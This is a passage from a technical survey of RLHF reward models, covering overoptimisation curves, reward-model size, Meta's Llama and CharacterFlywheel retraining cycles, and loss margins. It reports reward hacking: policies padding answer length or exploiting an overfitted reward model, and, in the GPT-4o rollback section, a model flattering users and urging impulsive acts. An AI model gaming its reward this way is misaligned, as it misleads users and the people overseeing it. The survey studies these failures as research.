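InstructGPT shows that a reward model about 30 times smaller than the policy can still train it usefully. But a KL penalty discouraged that policy from moving far from the SFT model, and a small reward model may fail under stronger optimisation.

### Anthropic's test with split labels

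Bai and colleagues studied stronger optimisation in their split-label experiment, where a second, "test" reward model checked the policy's scores. In one version, policies of all seven sizes trained against a 52-billion-parameter reward model. In the other, each policy trained against a reward model of its own size. Test reward models of every size scored all the policies throughout training.

Policies trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly on the largest test model. Small policy size alone can't explain this result, because the first version of the experiment included policies of the same sizes. Bai and colleagues concluded that larger reward models are more robust.

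Almost all the labelled answers came from 52-billion-parameter models, so the smallest policies wrote answers unlike those the reward models had learned from. Training these small policies was often unstable, but policies more than fifty times smaller than the reward model still improved against it. A small policy can therefore be trained against a large reward model, even when the labelled answers came from a different model.

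Bai and colleagues also noticed that for much of training, the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. They explain that when a policy changes by a small amount, its average reward usually changes in proportion to that amount, while the KL divergence changes in proportion to the amount squared. The square root of the divergence is therefore a natural measure of how far the policy has moved.

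### How overoptimisation depends on size

Gao and colleagues used this measure of distance in their experiment with gold and proxy reward models. Their gold model was the InstructGPT reward model. To compare sizes, they optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy in two ways: PPO without a KL penalty, and best-of-n sampling, which does not change the policy's weights.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing among 1,000 answers gives a divergence of about 5.9. The gold scores followed these curves:

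best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the initial policy. The constants α and β come from fitting the curves to data and differ between the two methods. Broadly, α describes how quickly the gold score rises and β how strongly overoptimisation lowers it again. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000 and confirmed that it predicted results up to n = 60,000. The curve for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the initial policy, where its slope is infinite.

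Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β).

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β. Setting this to zero gives log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at

d = e^(α/β − 1), with a gain of βd.

(A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score for best-of-n sampling, but this is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

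If α is 0.6 and β is 0.12, both invented values, the gain from best-of-n sampling peaks at 0.75, when d = 2.5 (a divergence of 6.25). Reaching that peak takes about 1,400 answers per prompt. With more than forty times as many answers (60,000), the gain falls to 0.70.

For reinforcement learning, suppose α is 0.36 and β is 0.12. The gain then peaks at 0.89, where d is 7.4 and the divergence is 55. Suppose a larger reward model has the same α but a β of 0.10. The gain then peaks at 1.35, where d is 13.5 and the divergence is 181. At that distance, the gain of the policy trained against the smaller model would have fallen to 0.65. In this example, reducing β by a sixth lets the policy move nearly twice as far before it starts to get worse.

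The real proxies behaved this way. In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every proxy size, while β fell smoothly as the proxies grew. In best-of-n sampling, both constants changed smoothly with size. KL distances aren't directly comparable between the two methods, because reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence for a similar gain. When the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score, the methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

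One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten answers to choose from, a proxy of 12 million parameters gave its highest score, 0.23, to "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With 100 answers, the winner was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. But individual prompts don't follow the average curve closely, and with 30,000 answers the winner was a sentence about potholes with a gold score of 0.55.

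### Labels, policy size and repeated training

More labels also helped in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but reward models of every size did little better than guessing until they had about 2,000 comparisons. After that, all of them improved with more labels, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Larger models did not need many fewer comparisons to start improving, which contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal results and may be peculiar to this set-up. The researchers also found weak evidence that two reward models with the same held-out loss withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and number of labels.

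The larger policy did not exploit the reward model faster than the smaller one. The 6-billion-parameter policy began with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but the two peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The researchers repeated the comparison with a much larger reward model and got similar results, but they tested only two sizes of policy.

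The curve for reinforcement learning also gives a prediction about retraining. Suppose a developer covers a distance d in k equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each stage, and that α and β stay the same. Each stage then contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), which makes the total gain

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Retraining thus adds βd log k, so by this formula a small reward model would benefit more from it, because its β is larger. The formula can't hold indefinitely, because it implies that a developer could raise the peak without limit by adding stages. Gao and colleagues expected it to fail once the stages became very short, and left testing its assumptions to others.

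All these results depend on a gold model with the same GPT-3 architecture as the proxies, and on labels that always agree with it. The constants probably won't transfer to human labels. The advantage of larger reward models is better supported, because Bai and colleagues had already seen it with human labels.

### Reasoning tasks and chat

Hou, Du and colleagues (*Does RLHF Scale?*, 2024) tested whether a larger reward model improves results on standard tests. They trained a 9-billion-parameter policy against reward models of 9 and 32 billion parameters. Both reward models learned from the same chat preferences, as well as the same maths and coding answers marked right or wrong. The table shows the policy's scores after PPO with four sampled answers per prompt.

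| Test | Before RL | With 9B reward model | With 32B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition maths) | 48.2 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 27.8 | 30.1 | 32.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 21.0 | 24.0 | 24.3 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 85.3 | 85.0 | 86.5 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 71.4 | 71.0 | 70.4 |

The larger reward model added two points or more on MATH and GPQA but hardly anything on programming. When the researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt, its lead on MATH shrank to half a point, so extra sampling partly made up for a smaller reward model. MMLU scores were slightly lower with the larger reward model.

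The result reversed on AlignBench, a Chinese test of how well a model's answers suit users. The researchers had removed its reasoning questions, and the policy trained with the smaller reward model did clearly better on the rest. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger reward model had fitted noise in the preference labels. Labels for maths answers have little such noise, because the answers are either right or wrong.

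They also trained policies of up to 200 billion parameters. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4 points for the smallest policy to 1.9 for the largest. The gain also shrank with policy size when the reward model had 200 billion parameters, so the size ratio between policy and reward model doesn't explain the decline. The result fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a better initial policy has less to gain.

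### A reward model ten times the size of the policy

Wang and colleagues went furthest in making the reward model larger than the policy. They trained one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with the same recipe against reward models of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. They tested the resulting policies on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user questions on which a judge model compares answers. They reported scores with and without style control, a statistical correction for features such as length and formatting.

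The policy trained against the largest reward model had the highest score with style control. The one trained against the 7-billion-parameter reward model scored much higher without style control than with it. Its training curves show that its reward rose largely because its answers grew longer, which explains the difference. Answer length stayed much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter reward model. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the policy trained against the largest reward model also scored about 3 points higher than the one trained against the smallest, while coding scores differed by less than a point.

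The standard recipe had no KL penalty, so the comparison was a hard test for the smaller reward models. In separate early experiments with the 7-billion-parameter model, the researchers used a weak KL penalty. They also averaged the loss over each answer before averaging across answers, and squeezed the rewards into a range from −1 to 1. Training then stayed stable for 950 steps instead of 350, and the best ArenaHard score rose from 46.6 to 50.8. With style control, it rose less, from 43.1 to 45.8. A different 8-billion-parameter policy, trained against the largest reward model, did about as well without any of these measures.

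These results seem to conflict with Hou and colleagues' finding on AlignBench. The two studies used different languages, labels and policies, and Hou and colleagues compared only two sizes of reward model on AlignBench. Style may also contribute to the difference. Wang and colleagues found that small reward models gave more weight to style, and a judge that favors long or heavily formatted answers would hide that fault.

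### Relative size and its cost

The evidence doesn't support a fixed ratio of reward model size to policy size. InstructGPT's reward model was far smaller than its largest policy, while Nvidia's was about ten times larger than the policy in its size study, and both produced useful policies. It makes more sense to choose the size based on the task and how hard the policy will train against the reward model. The case for a large reward model is strongest for mathematical and scientific reasoning, and for long runs with little or no KL penalty. For general chat, the benefit is less certain and probably depends on clean labels. A small reward model is easier to justify for a short run that stays close to the SFT model.

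By a rough calculation, replacing a 7-billion-parameter reward model with a 72-billion-parameter one nearly triples the computation needed to train a 7-billion-parameter policy. Processing a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six. The policy therefore needs about 56 billion operations to write a token and learn from it. Scoring that token takes another 14 billion with the smaller reward model, or 144 billion with the larger one. Training time should grow by less, because the policy writes one token at a time while the reward model processes a whole answer at once.

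The extra computation is much smaller for reasoning models. Wang and colleagues normally gave the reward model only the final answer, without the reasoning before it. If the policy writes 4,000 tokens, 500 of them in the final answer, moving from the 7- to the 72-billion-parameter reward model adds only about 28 per cent to the computation. They also used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt and needs no value function. A large reward model therefore no longer requires a second large model beside it, which removes one of the main reasons InstructGPT used a small reward model.

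The larger model still needs about 144 gigabytes of memory for its weights, at two bytes per parameter, and each retraining takes more compute. Sidahmed and colleagues reduced the memory and time needed for training with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. They trained less than 0.1 per cent of the parameters and got accuracy close to that of full training, especially with larger models. Peak memory fell to between 43 and 74 per cent of the usual amount, and training ran 1.15 to 1.9 times as fast. Scoring still takes as much compute as before because the finished reward model is the same size.

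## Retraining on fresh human labels in products, from Llama 2 in 2023

Between 2023 and 2026, Meta described three groups of chat models whose reward models it retrained as new human labels arrived. These projects were much larger than the earlier ones. For Llama 2 alone, Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons, almost nine times as many as Anthropic had used for its assistant in 2022. For the most recent models, Meta also tested each new version on randomly chosen users. OpenAI described a failed ChatGPT update in 2025 in which user feedback probably helped make the model worse.

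### Llama 2's weekly batches

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta turned language models of up to 70 billion parameters into chat assistants. Meta first fine-tuned the models on 27,540 example answers. The fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as those written by people, so Meta shifted more of the annotation effort to comparing answers.

An annotator wrote a prompt, read answers from two variants of the model, and chose one. They then rated it as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better than the other. Meta collected helpfulness and safety comparisons separately, because a detailed reply to a dangerous request can be both helpful and unsafe. Meta excluded safety comparisons in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one.

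The labels arrived in 14 weekly batches. Touvron and colleagues collected comparisons on the latest version of the chat model before training the next, to limit distribution shift. They also sampled answers from the previous version, so they could check without extra labeling that the latest one had not got worse.

The batches grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356 as Meta took on more annotators and the annotators became more efficient. Meta kept the old labels when it retrained, but because the batches grew, the first seven held only a fifth of the total and the last four held more than half. Interconnects' *Llama 2*, a commentary on the release, estimates that the labels would have cost more than $8 million at market rates in one passage and about $25 million in another.

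Later comparisons were also harder. Meta asked annotators to start with simple prompts and move on to complex ones, and the average answer grew from 159 tokens to 259. As the chat models improved, annotators rated a growing share of answer pairs as negligibly different in quality.

### Two reward models and one reward

Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. Before it had enough labels of its own, it used public preference data, including Anthropic's comparisons and a large set from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. Most of these labels were for answers quite unlike Llama 2's. Touvron and colleagues kept the public data anyway because they saw no harm from it and thought its variety might make the reward models harder to exploit. About a tenth of the safety model's training data was helpfulness data, which made the model better at ranking two safe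 answers.

PPO needs a single reward for each answer, so Meta combined the two scores, each between 0 and 1, with this rule:

- If the prompt carried a safety tag, or the safety score was below 0.15, the reward was the safety score.
- Otherwise, the reward was the helpfulness score.

Suppose an answer to an untagged question scores 0.8 for helpfulness. Its reward is 0.8 if its safety score is 0.6, but only 0.1 if its safety score is 0.1. On Meta's test set, 89 per cent of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, but only 55 per cent of all unsafe answers fell below it, so the tags on risky prompts were an important second safeguard. Meta then converted the reward back to an unbounded scale and standardised it to keep it in balance with the KL penalty.

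### Accuracy on clear and close pairs

Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing. Accuracy depended heavily on how strongly the annotator had preferred the chosen answer.

| Annotator's rating of the preferred answer | Helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs | Safety model on safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
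| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

The overall figures are low partly because Meta's pairs were difficult. The same helpfulness model scored 72.0 per cent on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, and GPT-4 scored only 58.6 per cent on Meta's when prompted to choose the better answer. Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on the clear pairs matters most for improving the chat model.

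Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether retraining is working. If half the pairs in a test set were significantly different and half negligibly different, the helpfulness model would score 67.7 per cent. If the next batch had a quarter significantly different and three quarters negligibly different, the same model would score 61.2 per cent, even though it was no worse at judging either kind.

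Touvron and colleagues also trained reward models of several sizes on the labels as they accumulated. Larger models were more accurate, and accuracy rose as batches were added and was still rising at the end. But each batch brought newer labels as well as more of them, so these curves can't separate the two effects. The accuracies in the table pool the held-out pairs from every batch. To show how fast a reward model went out of date, Meta would have had to report how accurate one trained on early batches was on later ones.

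### Five versions of the chat model

Meta trained five RLHF versions of Llama 2's chat models, V1 to V5. Through V4, it used only rejection sampling fine-tuning. It sampled answers from the 70-billion-parameter model, selected among them with the best reward model available at the time, and fine-tuned both that model and the smaller chat models on the selected answers. After V4, Meta added PPO, starting from the model that rejection sampling had produced.

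V3 was better overall but had lost some abilities. For example, it struggled more than earlier versions to write rhyming poems. Meta had trained it only on answers sampled from V2. Each new version started again from the base model, so V3 was unlikely to learn anything that rarely appeared among V2's selected answers. Meta trained later versions on the best samples from all earlier ones. Touvron and colleagues report that this fixed the problem and improved performance considerably, but give no figures. Keeping old labels in the reward model's training data could not have prevented the loss, because a reward model can only choose among the answers it receives.

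Meta chose the best candidate for each version using scores from its latest reward models, and later had people check the major versions. It also scored the chat models with another reward model, trained on public preference data, to see whether the two sets of scores would diverge. They did not, and Touvron and colleagues suggest that the repeated updates may be the reason. But Meta had also trained its own reward models on public data, so they could have shared some errors with the other model.

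Meta's reward models rated Llama 2 more favourably than other judges did. By their scores, the chat model had overtaken ChatGPT in both helpfulness and safety by V3. When GPT-4 was the judge, the final version had a smaller lead, with a win rate a little above 60 per cent. On a different set of about 4,000 prompts, human judges preferred the 70-billion-parameter model in 36 per cent of comparisons and ChatGPT in 32.5 per cent, and called the other 31.5 per cent ties.

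### Does a better reward model make a better chat model?

Touvron and colleagues call the reward model's accuracy one of the most important proxies for the final quality of the chat model. They also claim that, other things being equal, any improvement in the reward model directly improves the chat model.

Meta showed that its reward models became more accurate as labels accumulated, and that successive chat models got better. It assumed that the first improvement caused the second, but it also made other changes between versions. It added prompts, changed which samples it trained on, introduced a technique for following instructions through long conversations, and finally added PPO.

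The Llama 2 paper supports the claim by arguing that ranking two answers is unambiguous, whereas nobody has settled how to evaluate a chat model as a whole. This explains why reward model accuracy is convenient to measure, but accuracy could still be a poor predictor of the chat model's quality. A direct test would be to train two copies of the same policy against reward models of different accuracy and have people compare the results. Outside researchers couldn't easily run this test on Llama 2 because, as Interconnects noted, there was no sign that Meta would release the reward models or the labels.

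### What Llama 3 changed

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of a similar cycle, for models of up to 405 billion parameters. In each round, Meta collected new comparisons and trained a reward model on all the suitable comparisons gathered so far. The latest chat model generated 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, and Meta kept the one the reward model scored highest. Meta fine-tuned the pretrained model on these answers and other examples, and finished with DPO, which learns directly from preference pairs.

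Meta trained the reward model on comparisons from every round, but ran DPO mainly on the most recent batches, whose answers came from the best models of the previous rounds. Meta wanted the DPO pairs to resemble what the policy would write.

Meta also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less compute at this scale and gave better results, especially at following precise instructions. The reward model was therefore used mostly to choose among answers from a finished model, whose outputs annotators could already have compared, rather than to guide thousands of small updates to a changing policy. By the formula for best-of-n sampling, the best of 30 answers has a KL divergence of about 2.4 from the model that generated them, which leaves less room for overoptimisation within a round.

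Meta made several smaller changes to the reward model. It started training from the pretrained model instead of a chat model and dropped the margin term that Llama 2 had used in the loss. Annotators could edit the answer they preferred, so some prompts had three ranked answers instead of two.

Meta also discarded comparisons in which the preferred answer was only slightly or marginally better. This removes the noisiest labels. But close pairs had become more common as Llama 2 improved, so a developer who discards them may waste more of its labelling budget in each round. To limit this, Meta paired answers from models with different training and strengths, and gave annotators more complex prompts as Llama 3 improved.

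Meta filtered its fine-tuning data using both a freshly retrained reward model and Llama 3, which it prompted to grade the examples. The two methods often disagreed, and Meta kept examples that either one rated highly.

### Retraining for AI characters

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar cycle running on live traffic from a Meta product that lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta built 15 versions of the underlying model from Llama 3.1, deploying the 70-billion-parameter size. It tested the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and released the other eight three to six weeks apart, from August 2024 to March 2025.

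After each release, Meta drew a sample of real conversations, filtered them for privacy and safety, and removed near-duplicates. No character could supply more than 3 per cent of the sample. Annotators ranked alternative replies by how engaging they were, flagged needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrote poor replies. Meta dropped pairs whose replies differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model would not learn to rely on those features.

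Meta then trained two kinds of reward model on the rankings. One, trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, scored each reply separately and supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. The other took two replies as input and predicted which was better, and Meta used it only as an additional check. Meta trained the chat model with supervised fine-tuning on the highest-scoring replies, then DPO, then reinforcement learning.

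The Bradley–Terry loss leaves the overall level of scores on each prompt undetermined, which caused a problem when Nie and colleagues chose prompts for reinforcement learning. They first selected prompts with low average scores, treating them as difficult. But long conversations tended to get lower scores whatever their quality, and this selection made role-play and romantic conversations four times as common as they should have been. They switched to selecting prompts on which the scores of several replies varied widely.

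### Accuracy on new and old batches

Nie and colleagues report how each reward model did on later batches, which Touvron and colleagues do not. They trained four reward models, each on all the comparisons collected up to a date between September and December 2024, and tested each on four batches. The table gives pairwise accuracy on comparisons of replies to existing conversations.

| Reward model trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
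|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Each reward model was at least 72 per cent accurate on the newest batch in its training data, but at most 62 per cent accurate on any later batch. Meta also had annotators chat live with a character and compare its replies. On these comparisons, accuracy was 61 to 67 per cent on the newest batch a reward model had trained on and 50 to 55 per cent on later ones, so some reward models did no better than chance on comparisons collected a month later.

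Adding new data did not worsen performance on old batches. The December model did slightly better than the September model on the September batch. Nie and colleagues credit this partly to keeping the annotation guidelines as stable as possible, so that newer labels did not contradict older ones.

The table shows that retraining helped the reward model, but changes in the chat model may not be the main reason it was needed. If gradual changes in the chat model caused the errors, accuracy should keep falling with each later batch. The September model's accuracy dropped once and then stayed about level, at 57.2, 55.8 and 57.5 per cent on the next three batches.

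This looks more like the kind of difference that would appear between any two batches. Meta produced some of the alternative replies by sampling from a pool of models and others by prompting a model to rewrite a reply. The mix of these methods, the characters and the topics may all have changed from month to month. Nie and colleagues conclude that each batch captured fairly distinct preferences. If the difference arose because users' conversations had changed, the retrained model would score the next month's traffic more accurately, but if only Meta's method of collecting pairs had changed, much of the gain might not carry over to users.

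Noise in the test labels can also hide a real improvement. In a separate experiment, three annotators judged each pair. Training on the new data raised the scoring model's accuracy from 66.8 per cent to about 71 per cent on pairs where all three agreed. On a test set with one annotator's label per pair, chosen at random, accuracy barely changed from 59 per cent.

### Tests on users

Meta A/B tested each new version by randomly assigning some users to the new model and others to the current one. Each group typically received 10 per cent of traffic, and the results covered one week. Engagement breadth measures how regularly users in a group took part, and engagement depth measures the amount of use among those who took part at all.

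The table also gives the reward model's win rate, how often it scored the new version's reply above the previous version's on the same prompt. User traffic means prompts from the public, and internal traffic means prompts from staff and contractors testing the model.

| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
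| V9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | +0.1% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| V14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Six of the eight versions improved both measures, four of them (V10, V11, V13 and V14) by more than the margin of error. Nie and colleagues count seven, but they include V8, whose breadth figure is slightly negative.

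Random assignment makes these tests good evidence that one version engaged users more than another. They can't show how much of the difference came from retraining the reward model, because a new version could differ from the old one in many ways. For example, V9 introduced image generation on request, and Nie and colleagues attribute its gain in breadth to that feature. V10 could send images without being asked, which they describe as the main source of its gain. At some point Meta also changed its reinforcement learning algorithm, which added 1.5 per cent to breadth in a separate test.

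In a more relevant A/B test, Meta trained two policies from the same checkpoint, one on prompts from the latest model's traffic and one on prompts from earlier versions' traffic. The newer prompts increased depth by 10.6 per cent and breadth by 1.6 per cent. Each prompt includes the earlier part of its conversation, so the policy was learning to continue conversations like those it would actually have. But the test didn't vary the labels behind the reward, only the prompts.

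The same design could test retraining by training one policy against the newest reward model and another against the previous month's, with everything else equal. Nie and colleagues report no such test. Without a control group, a run of successful releases could mean that retraining mattered a great deal or that most of the gains came from new features and better prompts. The same uncertainty applies to the successive versions of Llama 2, and Meta's description of Llama 3's rounds includes no control group either.

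### Version 12

V12 had the highest win rate of any version on user traffic, at 70.7 per cent, but the worst result with users. Breadth did not change, and depth fell by 2.9 per cent, with a margin of error of 2.7 points. That fall is only just distinguishable from chance, but the previous version had raised depth by 18 per cent.

On internal traffic, V12's win rate was 43.7 per cent, so the reward model usually scored the new version below the old one. Nie and colleagues conclude that the policy had overfitted to the user conversations behind the reward model's training data, and had moved into a region where the reward model's scores were unreliable. Their second kind of reward model, which reads two replies together, also preferred V12 on user traffic, 66.8 per cent of the time. It was trained on the same kind of preference data, so it probably made some of the same errors.

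Meta was already retraining its reward models about once a month, so regular retraining did not prevent the failure. Afterwards, Meta adopted a rule that a new version's win rate should stay below 65 per cent, and ideally near 60. It also began treating a large gap between the win rates on user and internal traffic as a warning.

The results support the second precaution better than the first. Nie and colleagues write that V13 to V15 kept to the ceiling, but they report a win rate of 68.1 per cent on user traffic for V14, which also had the largest gain in breadth. V11, released before the rule, had reached 66.5 per cent and was also one of the best versions. So two of the three versions above the ceiling did very well. The gap between the two win rates was 27 points for V12, against 11 for V14 and 3 for V11. One failure isn't enough to establish what size of gap is dangerous, but the size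 of the gap does separate V12 from the successful versions.

Some faults have causes other than the reward model. In another experiment, Meta removed all emojis from the replies before the reward model scored them, so adding emojis could not raise the policy's reward. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues attribute the rise to the policy copying the style of earlier turns in the conversations it trained on. Retraining the reward model would not have fixed this, and they began to clean up the prompts instead.

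### Engagement and benefit to users

Nie and colleagues say their goal was to increase engagement, which is the company's target and differs from benefit to the user. Someone might chat with a character more because they enjoy the conversations or because they find it hard to stop, and both would count as success in the A/B tests. Meta did track some aspects of quality, such as the share of replies that broke a character's instructions, which fell from 26.6 per cent in V2 to 5.8 per cent in V8. But none of the published measures shows whether people were better off for using the product more.

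Meta also tried to learn directly from users' behaviour by training models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation or give a reply a thumbs-up. These predictions broadly agreed with the reward model about which versions were better, but Nie and colleagues judged them unsafe as a reward for reinforcement learning. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and compliments are common, so a policy could increase its reward through flattery. Users also tended to reward a final answer and ignore the clarifying question that had made it possible. After V12, Meta used the predictions only to help choose replies for fine-tuning.

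### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, after it added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the reward for GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

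OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and that the weight of each signal affects how the model behaves. OpenAI believes that the changes in this update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The new signal, based on user feedback, probably made the problem worse because such feedback can favour agreeable answers.

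This can happen even when the main signal has no fault. Suppose the reward is a weighted average of the main signal and predicted thumbs-ups, and a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the main signal but 3 points higher on predicted thumbs-ups. If predicted thumbs-ups have a weight of 10 per cent, the flattering answer's reward is 0.6 points lower than the honest one's. At 30 per cent, it is 0.2 points higher, and training favours the flattering answer.

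The feedback came from people using ChatGPT, so an out-of-date reward model is unlikely to be the main explanation. Fresh labels help only if they measure what the developer wants. But OpenAI calls its account an early assessment and reports no experiment that removed only the new signal. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

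Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. An A/B test can therefore make a harmful change look good if it measures success by the same behaviour that the faulty training signal rewarded. Meta's tests have the same risk because they also measure how much people use a model.

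OpenAI discloses less than Meta about how it maintains its reward models. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024, each with new post-training, but in its account it does not state whether it retrained the reward models each time, how many labels it collected, or which model's answers people judged. After the rollback, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even when A/B test results look good.

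## Margins and other changes to the reward model's loss, from 2023

Collecting new labels is slow and expensive, so researchers have also tried to make better use of existing labels by changing the reward model's loss. Some of the new losses use annotators' ratings of how much better one answer was than the other. Others are meant to stop the reward model from fitting mistaken labels or rewarding superficial features such as length. These losses add no judgements about unlabelled answers, but they can change how the reward model scores them. Most of the evidence is the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs, and few researchers have compared losses by training policies on the resulting reward models.

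### Why reward models train for one epoch

The reward models of InstructGPT and Llama 2 were trained for only one epoch, or pass through the training data, because longer training led to overfitting. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at Nvidia (2024) saw a similar problem in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, where they trained a 70-billion-parameter model on only 6,766 preference pairs. Training for more than one epoch drastically raised the loss on validation pairs and lowered the RewardBench score.

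*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) traces the problem to rare comparisons. In its example, the first of three possible answers has a true reward of 1 and the other two have 0. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people prefer the first answer to either of the others 73 per cent of the time. The data compare the first answer with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. That one comparison has a 27 per cent chance of favouring the third answer. If it does, the training loss keeps falling however high the third answer's score rises. A reward model trained to convergence would score the third answer far above the first, and a policy trained against it would learn to give the third answer.

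Stopping early prevents this. Zhu and colleagues show that after one training step from equal scores, an answer's score depends on its wins minus its losses. In the example, the first answer would typically have 731 wins and 270 losses, a net of 461, while the third would have a net of 1, so the first would still rank far above the third. A real reward model can't score each answer independently, because it uses the same weights for all of them, but a rare kind of answer with a few unlucky labels could cause similar trouble.

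Ouyang and colleagues also reduced overfitting within that one epoch by processing all the pairs from a ranking in the same update. A prompt with K answers has K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and its loss is their average:

loss = −[2 / (K(K − 1))] × Σ log σ(score of better answer − score of worse answer).

Processing the pairs together also saves computation, because the model scores each of the nine ranked answers once instead of scoring two answers for each of 36 pairs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta went further and placed the prompt and all its answers in one row of text, with the answers in random order. This only approximates scoring each answer separately, but Meta found that it made training more efficient without reducing accuracy.

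### Llama 2's margin

The Bradley–Terry loss ignores how strongly an annotator preferred an answer. For Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues used the annotators' four-level ratings to set a margin, m, which they subtracted from the score gap:

loss = −log σ(r_c − r_r − m).

Here r_c is the score of the preferred (chosen) answer and r_r is the score of the rejected one. If r_c is 1 higher than r_r, the loss is 0.31 with no margin, 0.69 with a margin of 1 and 2.13 with a margin of 3. Without a margin, equal scores would give a loss of 0.69, so with a margin of 1 the preferred answer must score one point higher to get the same loss.

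Meta tried two sets of margins on the helpfulness model. The table gives pairwise accuracy on held-out comparisons, grouped by the annotator's rating.

| Margins, from significantly to negligibly better | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small (1, 2/3, 1/3, 0) | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
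| Large (3, 2, 1, 0) | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The margins helped most on the clearest pairs. On near-ties, the large margin did slightly worse than the small one and about as well as no margin. All these effects are small. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each of 14 batches, so the standard error of each overall figure is at least 0.4 points. The differences between models are somewhat more reliable than the individual figures because Meta tested every model on the same pairs.

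A margin can also make the reward model overconfident. Suppose nine in ten annotators prefer the same answer, and all ten rate their choice as significantly better. The ordinary loss is lowest when the two answers' scores differ by 2.2, which gives the correct probability of 90 per cent. With a margin of 3, the loss is lowest at a difference of 5.1, and the predicted probability is 99.4 per cent. Unless the developer rescales the scores, the larger difference also carries more weight relative to the KL penalty. Touvron and colleagues observed that margins split the scores into two clusters, especially when the margin was large, and warned that PPO can be sensitive to such changes in the score distribution.

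Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 because its benefit shrank as the data grew. One plausible reason is that, with enough comparisons, a reward model can learn how much better one kind of answer is from how consistently annotators choose it. Meta had also started discarding close pairs, so the remaining ratings varied less. Lambert notes that most developers still reduce ratings to a choice between two answers, discarding the strength of the preference.

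### Three uses of the same ratings

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues compared three ways of handling the ratings on one dataset. Three to five annotators rated the answer they preferred in each pair as slightly better, better or much better, coded as m = 1, 2 or 3. The researchers averaged the three most similar ratings for each pair, then dropped pairs on which these ratings still differed widely and pairs with no clear overall preference.

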